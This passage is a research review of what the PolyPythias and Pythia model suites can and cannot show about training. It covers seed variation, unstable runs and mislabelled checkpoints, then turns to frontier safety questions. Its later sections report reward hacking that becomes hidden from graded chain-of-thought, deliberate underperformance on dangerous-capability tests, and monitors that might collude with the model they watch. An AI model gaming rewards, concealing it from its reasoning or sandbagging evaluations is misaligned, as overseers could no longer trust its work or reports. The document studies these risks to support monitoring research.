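Similar probe results don't imply that two models store information in the same places. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether individual units, the separate numbers that make up a model's internal state, match across models. They paired each unit in one model with the unit in another whose activity was most strongly correlated with it across a set of sentences, then measured each pair's correlation on different sentences.

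Two 160M Pythia models trained with different seeds scored 0.30 for how well their units matched. The average was 0.27 over 12 comparisons between Pythia 160M and other models, most of them from different families. The units therefore matched only slightly better when just the seed differed than when the whole model did.

De Varda and colleagues also rotated one model's internal state, which mixes the units but preserves the distances between sentences. The average score fell from 0.27 to 0.25, and the drop for the two Pythia seeds was similar. The drop appeared in every comparison, so individual units do recur to some extent, but most of the match remains after the units are mixed. A finding about one neuron in Pythia 160M is therefore unlikely to hold for the same neuron in another run.

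For pairs of seeds at all five sizes, the advantage of the original units over rotated ones grew from about 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end, with most of the growth after step 30,000. A separate measure, which compares the distances between sentences rather than individual units, kept rising during training at 160M and 410M but peaked and then declined in the small models. This pattern fits the late convergence Fehlauer and colleagues found in larger models. But the training comparison used only one pair of seeds per size, so it can't show how much the results vary from pair to pair.

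### Two unstable runs at 410M

Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, went wrong. Their training loss jumped suddenly (a loss spike), and they were the only runs whose final accuracy on any of four tests was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size.

The same runs are also outliers by other measures. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared the final predictions of the 410M models and found that seeds 3 and 4 differed from the other seeds much more than the other seeds differed from one another.

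Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for signs of trouble in the weights themselves, using what they call training maps:

1. For each checkpoint, they calculated 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size, their spread and how strongly each layer can amplify its input.
2. They fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics. It assumes that each checkpoint is in one of a few hidden states, each with its own typical statistics and its own chances of leading to each other state. They used five states.
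3. They worked out which state each checkpoint was in. The resulting sequence of states is the run's training map.

The stable runs passed through the five states in order, from 0 to 4. Seeds 3 and 4 at 410M entered state 2 too early, skipped state 3 and went straight to state 4. They later fell back to state 0, at about the time their accuracy dropped sharply. Their unusual path was therefore visible in the maps well before their test scores dropped.

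The table gives the average step of each transition and its variation between seeds. It leaves out the two unstable runs.

| Size | State 0 to 1 | State 1 to 2 | State 2 to 3 | State 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
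| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

In models up to 160M, runs with different seeds went through the transitions at close to the same steps. At 410M, the timing of the first three transitions varied by more than 20,000 steps even among the eight stable runs. The method may be partly responsible, because the states for that size were fitted to all ten runs, including the two unstable ones. The variation is still a reason for caution about treating one run of a larger model as representative.

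The maps are not yet much use as an early warning, because the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to make a reliable prediction. The number of checkpoints a 410M run spent in each state predicted its final accuracy with an R² of 0.99. But the fitted scores suggest that seed 4 alone accounts for about 80% of the variation, so the prediction mostly consists of recognizing one very bad run. States learned from the 31M, 70M or 160M models predicted accuracy nearly as well, but those learned from the 14M models did not.

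Researchers who use the 410M seeds should probably report results with and without the two unstable runs. Including them can distort an average, but leaving them out, while reasonable for a study of normal training, hides that two in ten runs at this size went wrong. Fehlauer and colleagues' five seeds included the unstable seed 3, which may have made their 410M models look less alike than stable runs would.

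### What a new seed changes

A new seed changes the initial weights and the order of the documents. It also changes the training sequences, because the software shuffles the documents before joining them and cutting them into sequences. A sequence from one run therefore doesn't exist in another, so van der Wal and colleagues use the term "batch composition" instead of "data order".

The Pythia memorization test uses the first 64 tokens of each sequence, so applying it to a run with another seed would test different passages. To compare memorization across seeds, a researcher has to choose passages first and then find where each run trained on them.

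Each of the ten runs stops short of one full pass through the standard Pile, leaving out up to a tenth of the text, and different seeds presumably leave out different parts. Comparing the runs that trained on a passage with those that missed it would directly estimate counterfactual memorization without any new training. Duplicates would complicate this comparison, and few passages would be missing from more than two or three runs.

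The ordinary PolyPythias runs can't show whether a difference in behavior between two seeds comes from the initial weights or the data order. The 160M models come with six more runs meant to separate the two. On the models' page, van der Wal and colleagues describe three "data-seed" runs, which keep the original initial weights and change the data order, and three "weight-seed" runs, which keep the original data order and change the initial weights.

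However, the released files don't match that description. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, report that the weight-seed runs have the same initial weights and data order as the original, and that the data orders of the data-seed runs don't match their labels. If this is right, the weight-seed runs are repeats of the original run. They would be useless for their intended purpose, but they could show how much rounding differences alone change a model over 143,000 steps, which would be a valuable control for retraining interventions.

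Tang and colleagues studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from another model's apparently unrelated output. They trained a "teacher" to favour a certain animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" on those numbers. They then checked whether the student was more likely to name that animal than all the control students, which had trained on numbers from an unbiased model. To replace the faulty weight-seed runs, they added two models with the same data order but different initial weights.

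| What the teacher and student share | Students above every control | Typical gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared initial weights made transfer much stronger, while a shared data order made little difference. Two models that start from the same weights evidently stay more compatible, even after training on 300 billion tokens in different orders. Transfer is only one kind of similarity, and the third row depends on very few models. But the result shows why separate seeds are useful, since the ordinary runs would have shown only that different models transfer preferences weakly.

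The labelling errors may also affect other work. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each training text moved a model toward its final weights. Literature had more influence early in training, while science and technology had more later. The paper reports that this pattern was broadly consistent across 18 Pythia and PolyPythias runs, although seed 3 at 410M was again unusual.

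Three of the 18 runs are weight-seed runs, so they may be near-copies of one another. If the data order was mislabelled for the three data-seed runs, the team tested texts that the model had seen at some other point in training. The main result doesn't depend on these six runs, because the same pattern appeared in the ordinary seeds, but the team's comparison of the effects of data order and initial weights is much less reliable.

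### Which claims are safer now

Claims about when broad changes happen are the best supported. The early reliance on word frequencies, the improvement that begins around step 1,000 and the later settling of internal representations all recur across seeds in models with up to 410M parameters. The early shift toward male words and the temporary failure on the name task recur too. Averages over many questions or texts are also fairly reliable, except in unstable runs.

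A single run is weaker evidence for claims about specific details than for claims about general patterns. Another run of the same model may well answer a given question differently, predict a different rare word or use other units for the same job. This suggests that a circuit's general method is more likely to recur across runs than the role of a specific head, such as (4,6) in the 160M model. Researchers can often check whether a finding recurs with little compute. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), for example, repeated its analysis of attention heads on all nine new 14M runs at every checkpoint.

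A large, steady trend across the eight model sizes is unlikely to be chance, but a small difference between two neighbouring sizes could be. For models with 410M parameters or fewer, researchers can compare that difference with the variation between seeds. Larger models have only one run per dataset.

None of this shows that a 12B run is typical. Two of the ten runs at 410M, the largest size tested, were unstable, while none of the 40 smaller runs were. Two failures in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The 1B model's loss also spiked until EleutherAI changed the model's number format. The 12B model has a lower learning rate than the 410M model, which should make training more stable, but it is also deeper and five times as wide, so the smaller runs don't show whether it is more or less stable overall.

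Among models of up to 410M parameters, runs of the larger ones with different seeds became more alike late in training. If that trend continues at larger sizes, two 12B runs might agree better than two 410M runs do, but 12B is almost 30 times the size of the largest model compared.

Direct evidence would require more large runs. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten 7-billion-parameter models trained with different seeds on 210 billion tokens, but the models' checkpoints are not public. Nine more runs of Pythia 12B would take about 650,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $2 million at the price implied by the 2023 estimate. Even two or three more runs would help, since they could reveal a result that fails to recur.

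## Questions about frontier models that the suite cannot answer

More training runs would make Pythia's results more reliable, but those results still would not cover abilities the models lack or kinds of training they never had. A developer in 2026 may want to know when a model began to cheat on coding tasks or behave differently in tests. Researchers cannot answer either question with Pythia. Its models may lack the relevant ability or training stage, or the scale and data of current systems, and a trend among small models may not continue in large ones. These limits often overlap, but they have different remedies.

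### Abilities the models never learned

Biderman and colleagues report that Pythia 12B scores 0.318 on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and 0.224 on LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning about short passages. Most questions in both tests have four options, so guessing would score about 0.25.

LogiQA accuracy is probably almost flat across the 154 checkpoints, so plotting it would not reveal when logical reasoning develops or which text it depends on. Retraining with some text removed would not reveal this either, because removing text can't take away an ability the model doesn't have.

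A model can improve while its score stays near chance, though. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Olmo 3* when they used small models to make design decisions for larger ones. On some tasks the small models scored at chance, and differences between them were hard to distinguish from noise. The team averaged scores over related tests, developed substitute measures for small models, and either added questions to noisy tests or dropped them.

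Researchers could measure the probability that Pythia assigns to a correct written solution to a math problem. But this probability also rises as a model gets better at predicting ordinary mathematical wording, so an increase would not prove that the model can reason.

Small size is only part of the explanation, because a small model can evidently do a good deal of mathematics if its training suits the task. In November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmicro, a suite of five small open models. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters, less than a quarter as many as Pythia 12B. According to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese news summary, this model solved 37.4% of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, before reinforcement learning and 77.3% after.

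### Training stages that Pythia lacks

Pythia's training stopped after pretraining. OLMo 3, another family of open models from Ai2, is a good example of what developers now add. As Ettinger and colleagues describe it, the reasoning version of the 32-billion-parameter model went through six stages:

1. Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens, largely from the web.
2. Midtraining on selected text, including mathematics, code, instructions and examples of written reasoning. Each of two parallel runs used 100 billion tokens.
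3. Training on long documents, for another 100 billion tokens.
4. Supervised fine-tuning on example responses, many with long written reasoning.
5. Preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses.
6. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives rewards for good ones. For mathematics and code, software can check the answers automatically.

These changes can greatly improve a model's performance. The latest version, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, scores 78.1% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, while the assistant version of OLMo 2 with the same number of parameters scores 0.9%. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the OLMo 2 family was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, so size and quantity of text can't explain the difference. But the content of the text also changed, so the later stages may not account for all of the improvement.

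Researchers can post-train a Pythia model themselves, but reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. With eight attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 94% chance of at least one success. For a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is 0.8%, so most of the computation is wasted. Researchers could train Pythia models on easier problems, but the results might not apply to the hard tasks that developers use to train current models.

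Post-training may also change mechanisms that formed during pretraining, so a history of a mechanism that ends with pretraining could easily be incomplete. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions and concludes that post-training changes how models read out information they already represent. This process may therefore keep changing long after the first 1% or so of training, when He and colleagues found that the output layer of Pythia models reorganized. However, "reading out" may not mean quite the same thing in the two studies.

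The length of pretraining also affects later stages of training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) tested this with public checkpoints of OLMo and Amber models, the latest taken after 3.9 trillion tokens. Pythia's checkpoints stop at 0.3 trillion, so they cannot show an effect that begins at 2 trillion.

### Less text, shorter contexts and an older design

Llama 3 used 15 trillion training tokens, 50 times as many as Pythia, while the Hubble models used at most 500 billion. By the usual formula for training compute, pretraining OLMo 3 32B took about 10²⁴ operations, roughly 50 times as many as Pythia 12B, and OLMo 3 is modest compared with the largest companies' models.

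The training text also differs. EleutherAI finished the Pile in 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, so it contains few conversations with AI assistants and little discussion of how developers test them. Ai2 deliberately included instructions and written reasoning in OLMo 3's midtraining text. A base model from 2026 may therefore already have learned some of an assistant's habits, and a Pythia model is a poor guide to what a model is like when post-training now begins. Ai2 also repeats high-quality text on purpose, while most repetition in the Pile's web pages and licences was accidental, so estimates of how much a model memorizes would have to account for this difference.

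Pythia's context (the amount of text it can process at once) is 2,048 tokens, or perhaps 1,500 English words, while OLMo 3's is about 65,000 tokens. Written reasoning about a hard problem can easily exceed Pythia's context alone. Researchers can use Pythia to study how an induction head copies a name from 1,000 tokens earlier, but not how a model keeps track of an instruction over 50,000 tokens of work.

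Some newer models also use components that Pythia lacks. Every Pythia layer has attention heads, which can attend to any earlier token. In Olmicro, only one layer in five does, and the other four use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory. According to oaoage, this cuts the 2.7B model's estimated memory for a 64,000-token context from 7.50 to 1.55 GiB. A model built this way might still form induction heads in its few attention layers, or it might do part of the copying in the recurrent ones, and we can't tell which from the usual two-head account.

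### Trends that may not continue

Pythia's eight main sizes cover a 170-fold range, but extending trends from smaller to larger models would sometimes have failed even within the suite. The models below 1 billion parameters show almost no multiplication ability and no large performance gap between common and rare numbers, so extrapolating from them would have missed both in the larger models. On the name task, the 6.9B and 12B models learned more slowly than several smaller ones.

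Tasks with many steps are especially hard to predict. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, all of which must be right, and that errors are independent:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |

When a task counts as solved only if every step is correct, steady improvement in the individual steps can look like a sudden new ability, much as small changes in token probabilities can make exact memorization seem emergent. Measuring each step separately would reveal the gradual trend, but researchers would need to know what the steps are, and nobody has a reliable list for a behaviour such as deceiving an overseer.

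Ettinger and colleagues relied on small models for many of their decisions, which suggests that extrapolation can be useful, but they could check their forecasts when they trained the large model. With Pythia, the closest equivalent is to fit a trend to the models up to 2.8B and see whether it predicts the results for 6.9B and 12B. A trend that fails this test should not be extrapolated to larger models, and even one that passes may not hold at a much larger scale or after reinforcement learning.

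### Deception, reward hacking and awareness of tests

The limits are most serious for questions about how dangerous behaviour arises during training.

| Question | What Pythia lacks | What it could still test |
|---|---|---|
| When does a model start to exploit flaws in its rewards? | Any rewards to exploit | Whether a base model can already recognize the shortcut |
| When does a model start to behave differently in tests? | A stable way of behaving outside them | Whether its internal activity separates test questions from other text |
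| When does a model learn to deceive people? | An aim that a false statement could serve | How often a deception detector reacts to ordinary mistakes |
| Does training make written reasoning less informative? | Long written reasoning and reinforcement learning | Very little |

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the intended task, for example by changing a program's tests instead of fixing the program. Pythia's training only penalized wrong predictions of the next token, so its models can write about cheating but have had no chance to learn that cheating can earn a high reward.

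Awareness of tests is a slightly different case, because a Pythia model has read many exam questions and could well represent them differently from news stories. The worry, though, is that a model will recognize a safety test and hide what it can do. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Pythia 12B performs near chance on many hard questions, so deliberate underperformance would be difficult to detect, and there is no reason to expect it.

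For research on deception, Pythia may be most useful as a harmless comparison. Comparing what a model represents internally with what it outputs is a natural way to look for lying, but the two can also differ when the model isn't lying. Early in training, for example, the 6.9B model represented whether a subject was singular or plural before its choice of verb reflected this. A detector that flags every such gap would raise many false alarms, and researchers could measure how many by running it on Pythia's early checkpoints.

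The last question in the table concerns a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to catch bad intentions early. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that more reinforcement learning could make this reasoning drift from readable language. Even a reward based only on the final answer could affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. If training favours answers that look good to a grader, the reasoning may start to look good too. Testing this requires a model that reasons in writing and checkpoints saved while it was learning to do so.

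### What small open models can still test

Small models are most useful for testing methods. Researchers know Pythia's training text and its order, so they can often check whether a new technique gives the right answer. For example, a test that detects a model's data order works on both Pythia and OLMo. If a technique fails where the answer is known, researchers have less reason to trust it on a frontier model. But a failure isn't always conclusive, because a method for finding circuits, for instance, might do badly on Pythia only because the model had barely learned the task.

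Some findings also carry over to other models. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues repeated their study of word forms on OLMo 3 7B, which has a different design and was trained on nearly 20 times as much text. By the end of training, both families favoured the correct form by a similar factor, and in both this preference levelled off long before the internal representations of the words settled.

The timing in tokens differed between Pythia and OLMo 3. The preference for correct forms levelled off after 1–10 billion tokens in Pythia and 10–100 billion in OLMo 3. Representations settled after about 100 billion tokens in Pythia and 2 trillion in OLMo 3, about a third of the way through training in both cases. That match may mostly reflect the measure, which compares each checkpoint with the finished model. A statement such as "this ability appears after 2 billion tokens" should be tested before it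 is applied to another model family.

In the same study, when asked to pick three very different words from a list of ten, OLMo 3 assigned a rising probability to the most varied choice, "female, chalk, vegetable", while Pythia 70M and 12B did not. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger scale of OLMo 3's training data. But across 16 such lists, neither family clearly preferred varied words over similar ones, and the models differ in too many ways for one example to identify the cause.

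### What later open models add

Several open releases now cover what Pythia lacks, though no single one replaces it.

| Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B, 32B | Up to 6 trillion | Midtraining and post-training |
| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | Up to 5.9 trillion in pretraining | Checkpoints from every stage, including reinforcement learning |
| Deep Ignorance | 6.9B | 550 billion | Matching models with and without certain text |
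| Olmicro | 275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B, 2.7B | – | 1,707 checkpoints, 64,000-token context |

OLMo 3 is the most useful for questions about post-training. Ai2 trained separate versions of the same 7B base model for written reasoning, for ordinary conversation, and with reinforcement learning alone. If a behaviour appears in the reasoning version but not in the conversational one, pretraining alone can't explain it. *Represented but misread* used these versions, along with checkpoints from OLMo 2 and the Swiss model Apertus, to follow a change from one training stage to the next.

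The branch with reinforcement learning alone also addresses a problem with closed training data. If a base model has already trained on the test questions, meaningless rewards can improve its score as much as correct ones, because any further training may bring out memorized answers. Ettinger and colleagues removed overlapping material from their reinforcement-learning data and released the pretraining text, so others can check whether a gain came from earlier exposure to the test questions.

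OLMo 3 is less suited than Pythia to comparisons across sizes because it comes in only two, and it has no public checkpoints from the very start of training, when word forms begin to develop. Its training history is also more complicated, since Ai2 ran midtraining for the 32B model twice in parallel and merged the resulting models. A researcher studying how one document affected the merged model would have to consider both runs.

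Retraining the 32B model is expensive. Repeating the last 7% of its pretraining, the same share as in Pythia's pronoun experiment, would take about 68,000 GPU-hours at the speed Ettinger and colleagues recorded. That is roughly $137,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour they assume, and a control run would double it. The full development run, including post-training, cost about $2.75 million at the same rate.

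In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with the architecture of Pythia 6.9B to test whether removing text about dangerous biology before training would leave a model without that knowledge. The work came from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

The team's filter first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In one version, the team removed all of these. In another, they used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the data for the final 50 billion tokens. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

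The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and showed no decline in unrelated abilities. It was also hard to teach them the missing knowledge, even with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, so filtering would not prevent misuse of a model that can search the web.

This is much stronger evidence about the effect of training text than a late edit can provide, and it comes from a model of Pythia's size. But O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much text rather than too little, so the missing 8% includes a lot of ordinary biology, and a difference between the models can't be traced to a particular document. They also left out instruction tuning, which rules out most questions about assistants.

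Olmicro is the closest thing to a new Pythia. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents it as a modern suite for researchers with modest computing resources and names Pythia as one of the most widely used earlier suites. Olmicro averages about 340 checkpoints per model. Its largest model is much smaller than Pythia 12B, so it improves on Pythia's design and training more than on its range of model sizes. Researchers could use it to test whether the stages found in Pythia recur in a model that has attention in only a fifth of its layers.

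### What still depends on laboratories

These releases are all much smaller than the largest commercial models, so most evidence about how those models change during training comes from the companies that make them.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that lower perplexity in the base model and some architectural changes make models better at reasoning without a written chain of thought. It also found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can give models more control over what they write. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but the team concludes that monitoring will get harder as models become more capable.

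*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage of the Gemini 4 Argon safety report about a training run in which the grader could see a model's written reasoning. Google found that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of reward hacking that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Outsiders could test part of the OpenAI result. OLMo's pretraining checkpoints have a wide range of perplexities, and researchers could measure how well each one solves problems without writing out its reasoning. Pythia would be adequate for very easy problems. The part about reinforcement learning is harder to test at a relevant scale.

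Google's result comes from a single small run that was not part of any production model. Talk of hacking did not drop in a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, which suggests that grading the reasoning caused the drop. Google also found that solutions with signs of hacking became 26% more common. If hacking itself rose by that much, openly mentioned hacking fell by only about 10%, far less than the 61% drop in the associated words. The three figures probably measure different things, but checking this would require the transcripts.

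Outside experts can at least examine a laboratory's reasoning. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by a reviewer at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, assesses OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which it accidentally graded models' reasoning during training. OpenAI had concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have made its models much harder to monitor. The reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have caused. Such reviews are useful, but outside reviewers can only assess the experiments that the company chose to run and share.

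### Access for outsiders

Under two proposals from late 2026, companies would publish measurements rather than checkpoints. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes a sequence of five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to succeed, and proposes an indicator for each. One condition is that the monitor catches harmful behaviour, which it may not do if it is too weak or cooperates with the model it is watching. If several indicators deteriorate at once, monitoring first failed at the earliest broken condition in the sequence.

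draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, makes a narrower request. Every frontier laboratory should publish how its base models' perplexity relates to the length of tasks they can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. This would take little effort for a company that already has both numbers. It would also help outsiders see whether a trend holds across companies.

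Pythia was so productive because anyone could run new tests on it, which published figures would not allow. Access to checkpoints could take several forms, with quite different risks.

| Arrangement | What outsiders could study | Main costs and risks |
|---|---|---|
| The company publishes measurements | Trends it has already measured | Selective reporting |
| The company runs outsiders' tests on saved checkpoints | When a behaviour appears | Staff time, and test questions leaking into later training |
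| Researchers inspect checkpoints on the company's computers | Internal mechanisms | Theft of weights, exposure of trade secrets |
| Anyone can download the checkpoints | All of these, plus the effects of retraining | Misuse that nobody can reverse |

Public release is by far the riskiest way to share checkpoints. Those from before safety training haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and O'Brien and colleagues note that attackers can undo existing safeguards in open models with a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. Once people have copies, the developer can't recall them. A series of checkpoints, with the data order, would also give competitors a fairly detailed record of how to build the model.

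Storage is a smaller obstacle, but not a trivial one. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 2 terabytes per checkpoint at 16-bit precision, or 308 terabytes for 154 checkpoints, the number Pythia provides for each model. Saving optimizer states would take several times more space. A company could reduce the total by keeping perhaps 20 checkpoints from each stage of training, which would be enough to find roughly when most behaviours appear.

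Having the company run outsiders' tests seems the most promising compromise for safety questions. To find out when a model began to exploit its rewards, a researcher needs its answers at successive checkpoints, not the weights. To prevent selective reporting, the company would have to agree in advance which checkpoints to test and publish all the results. It should also keep the test questions out of its training data, since a model trained on a test for deception may learn to pass it without becoming more honest.
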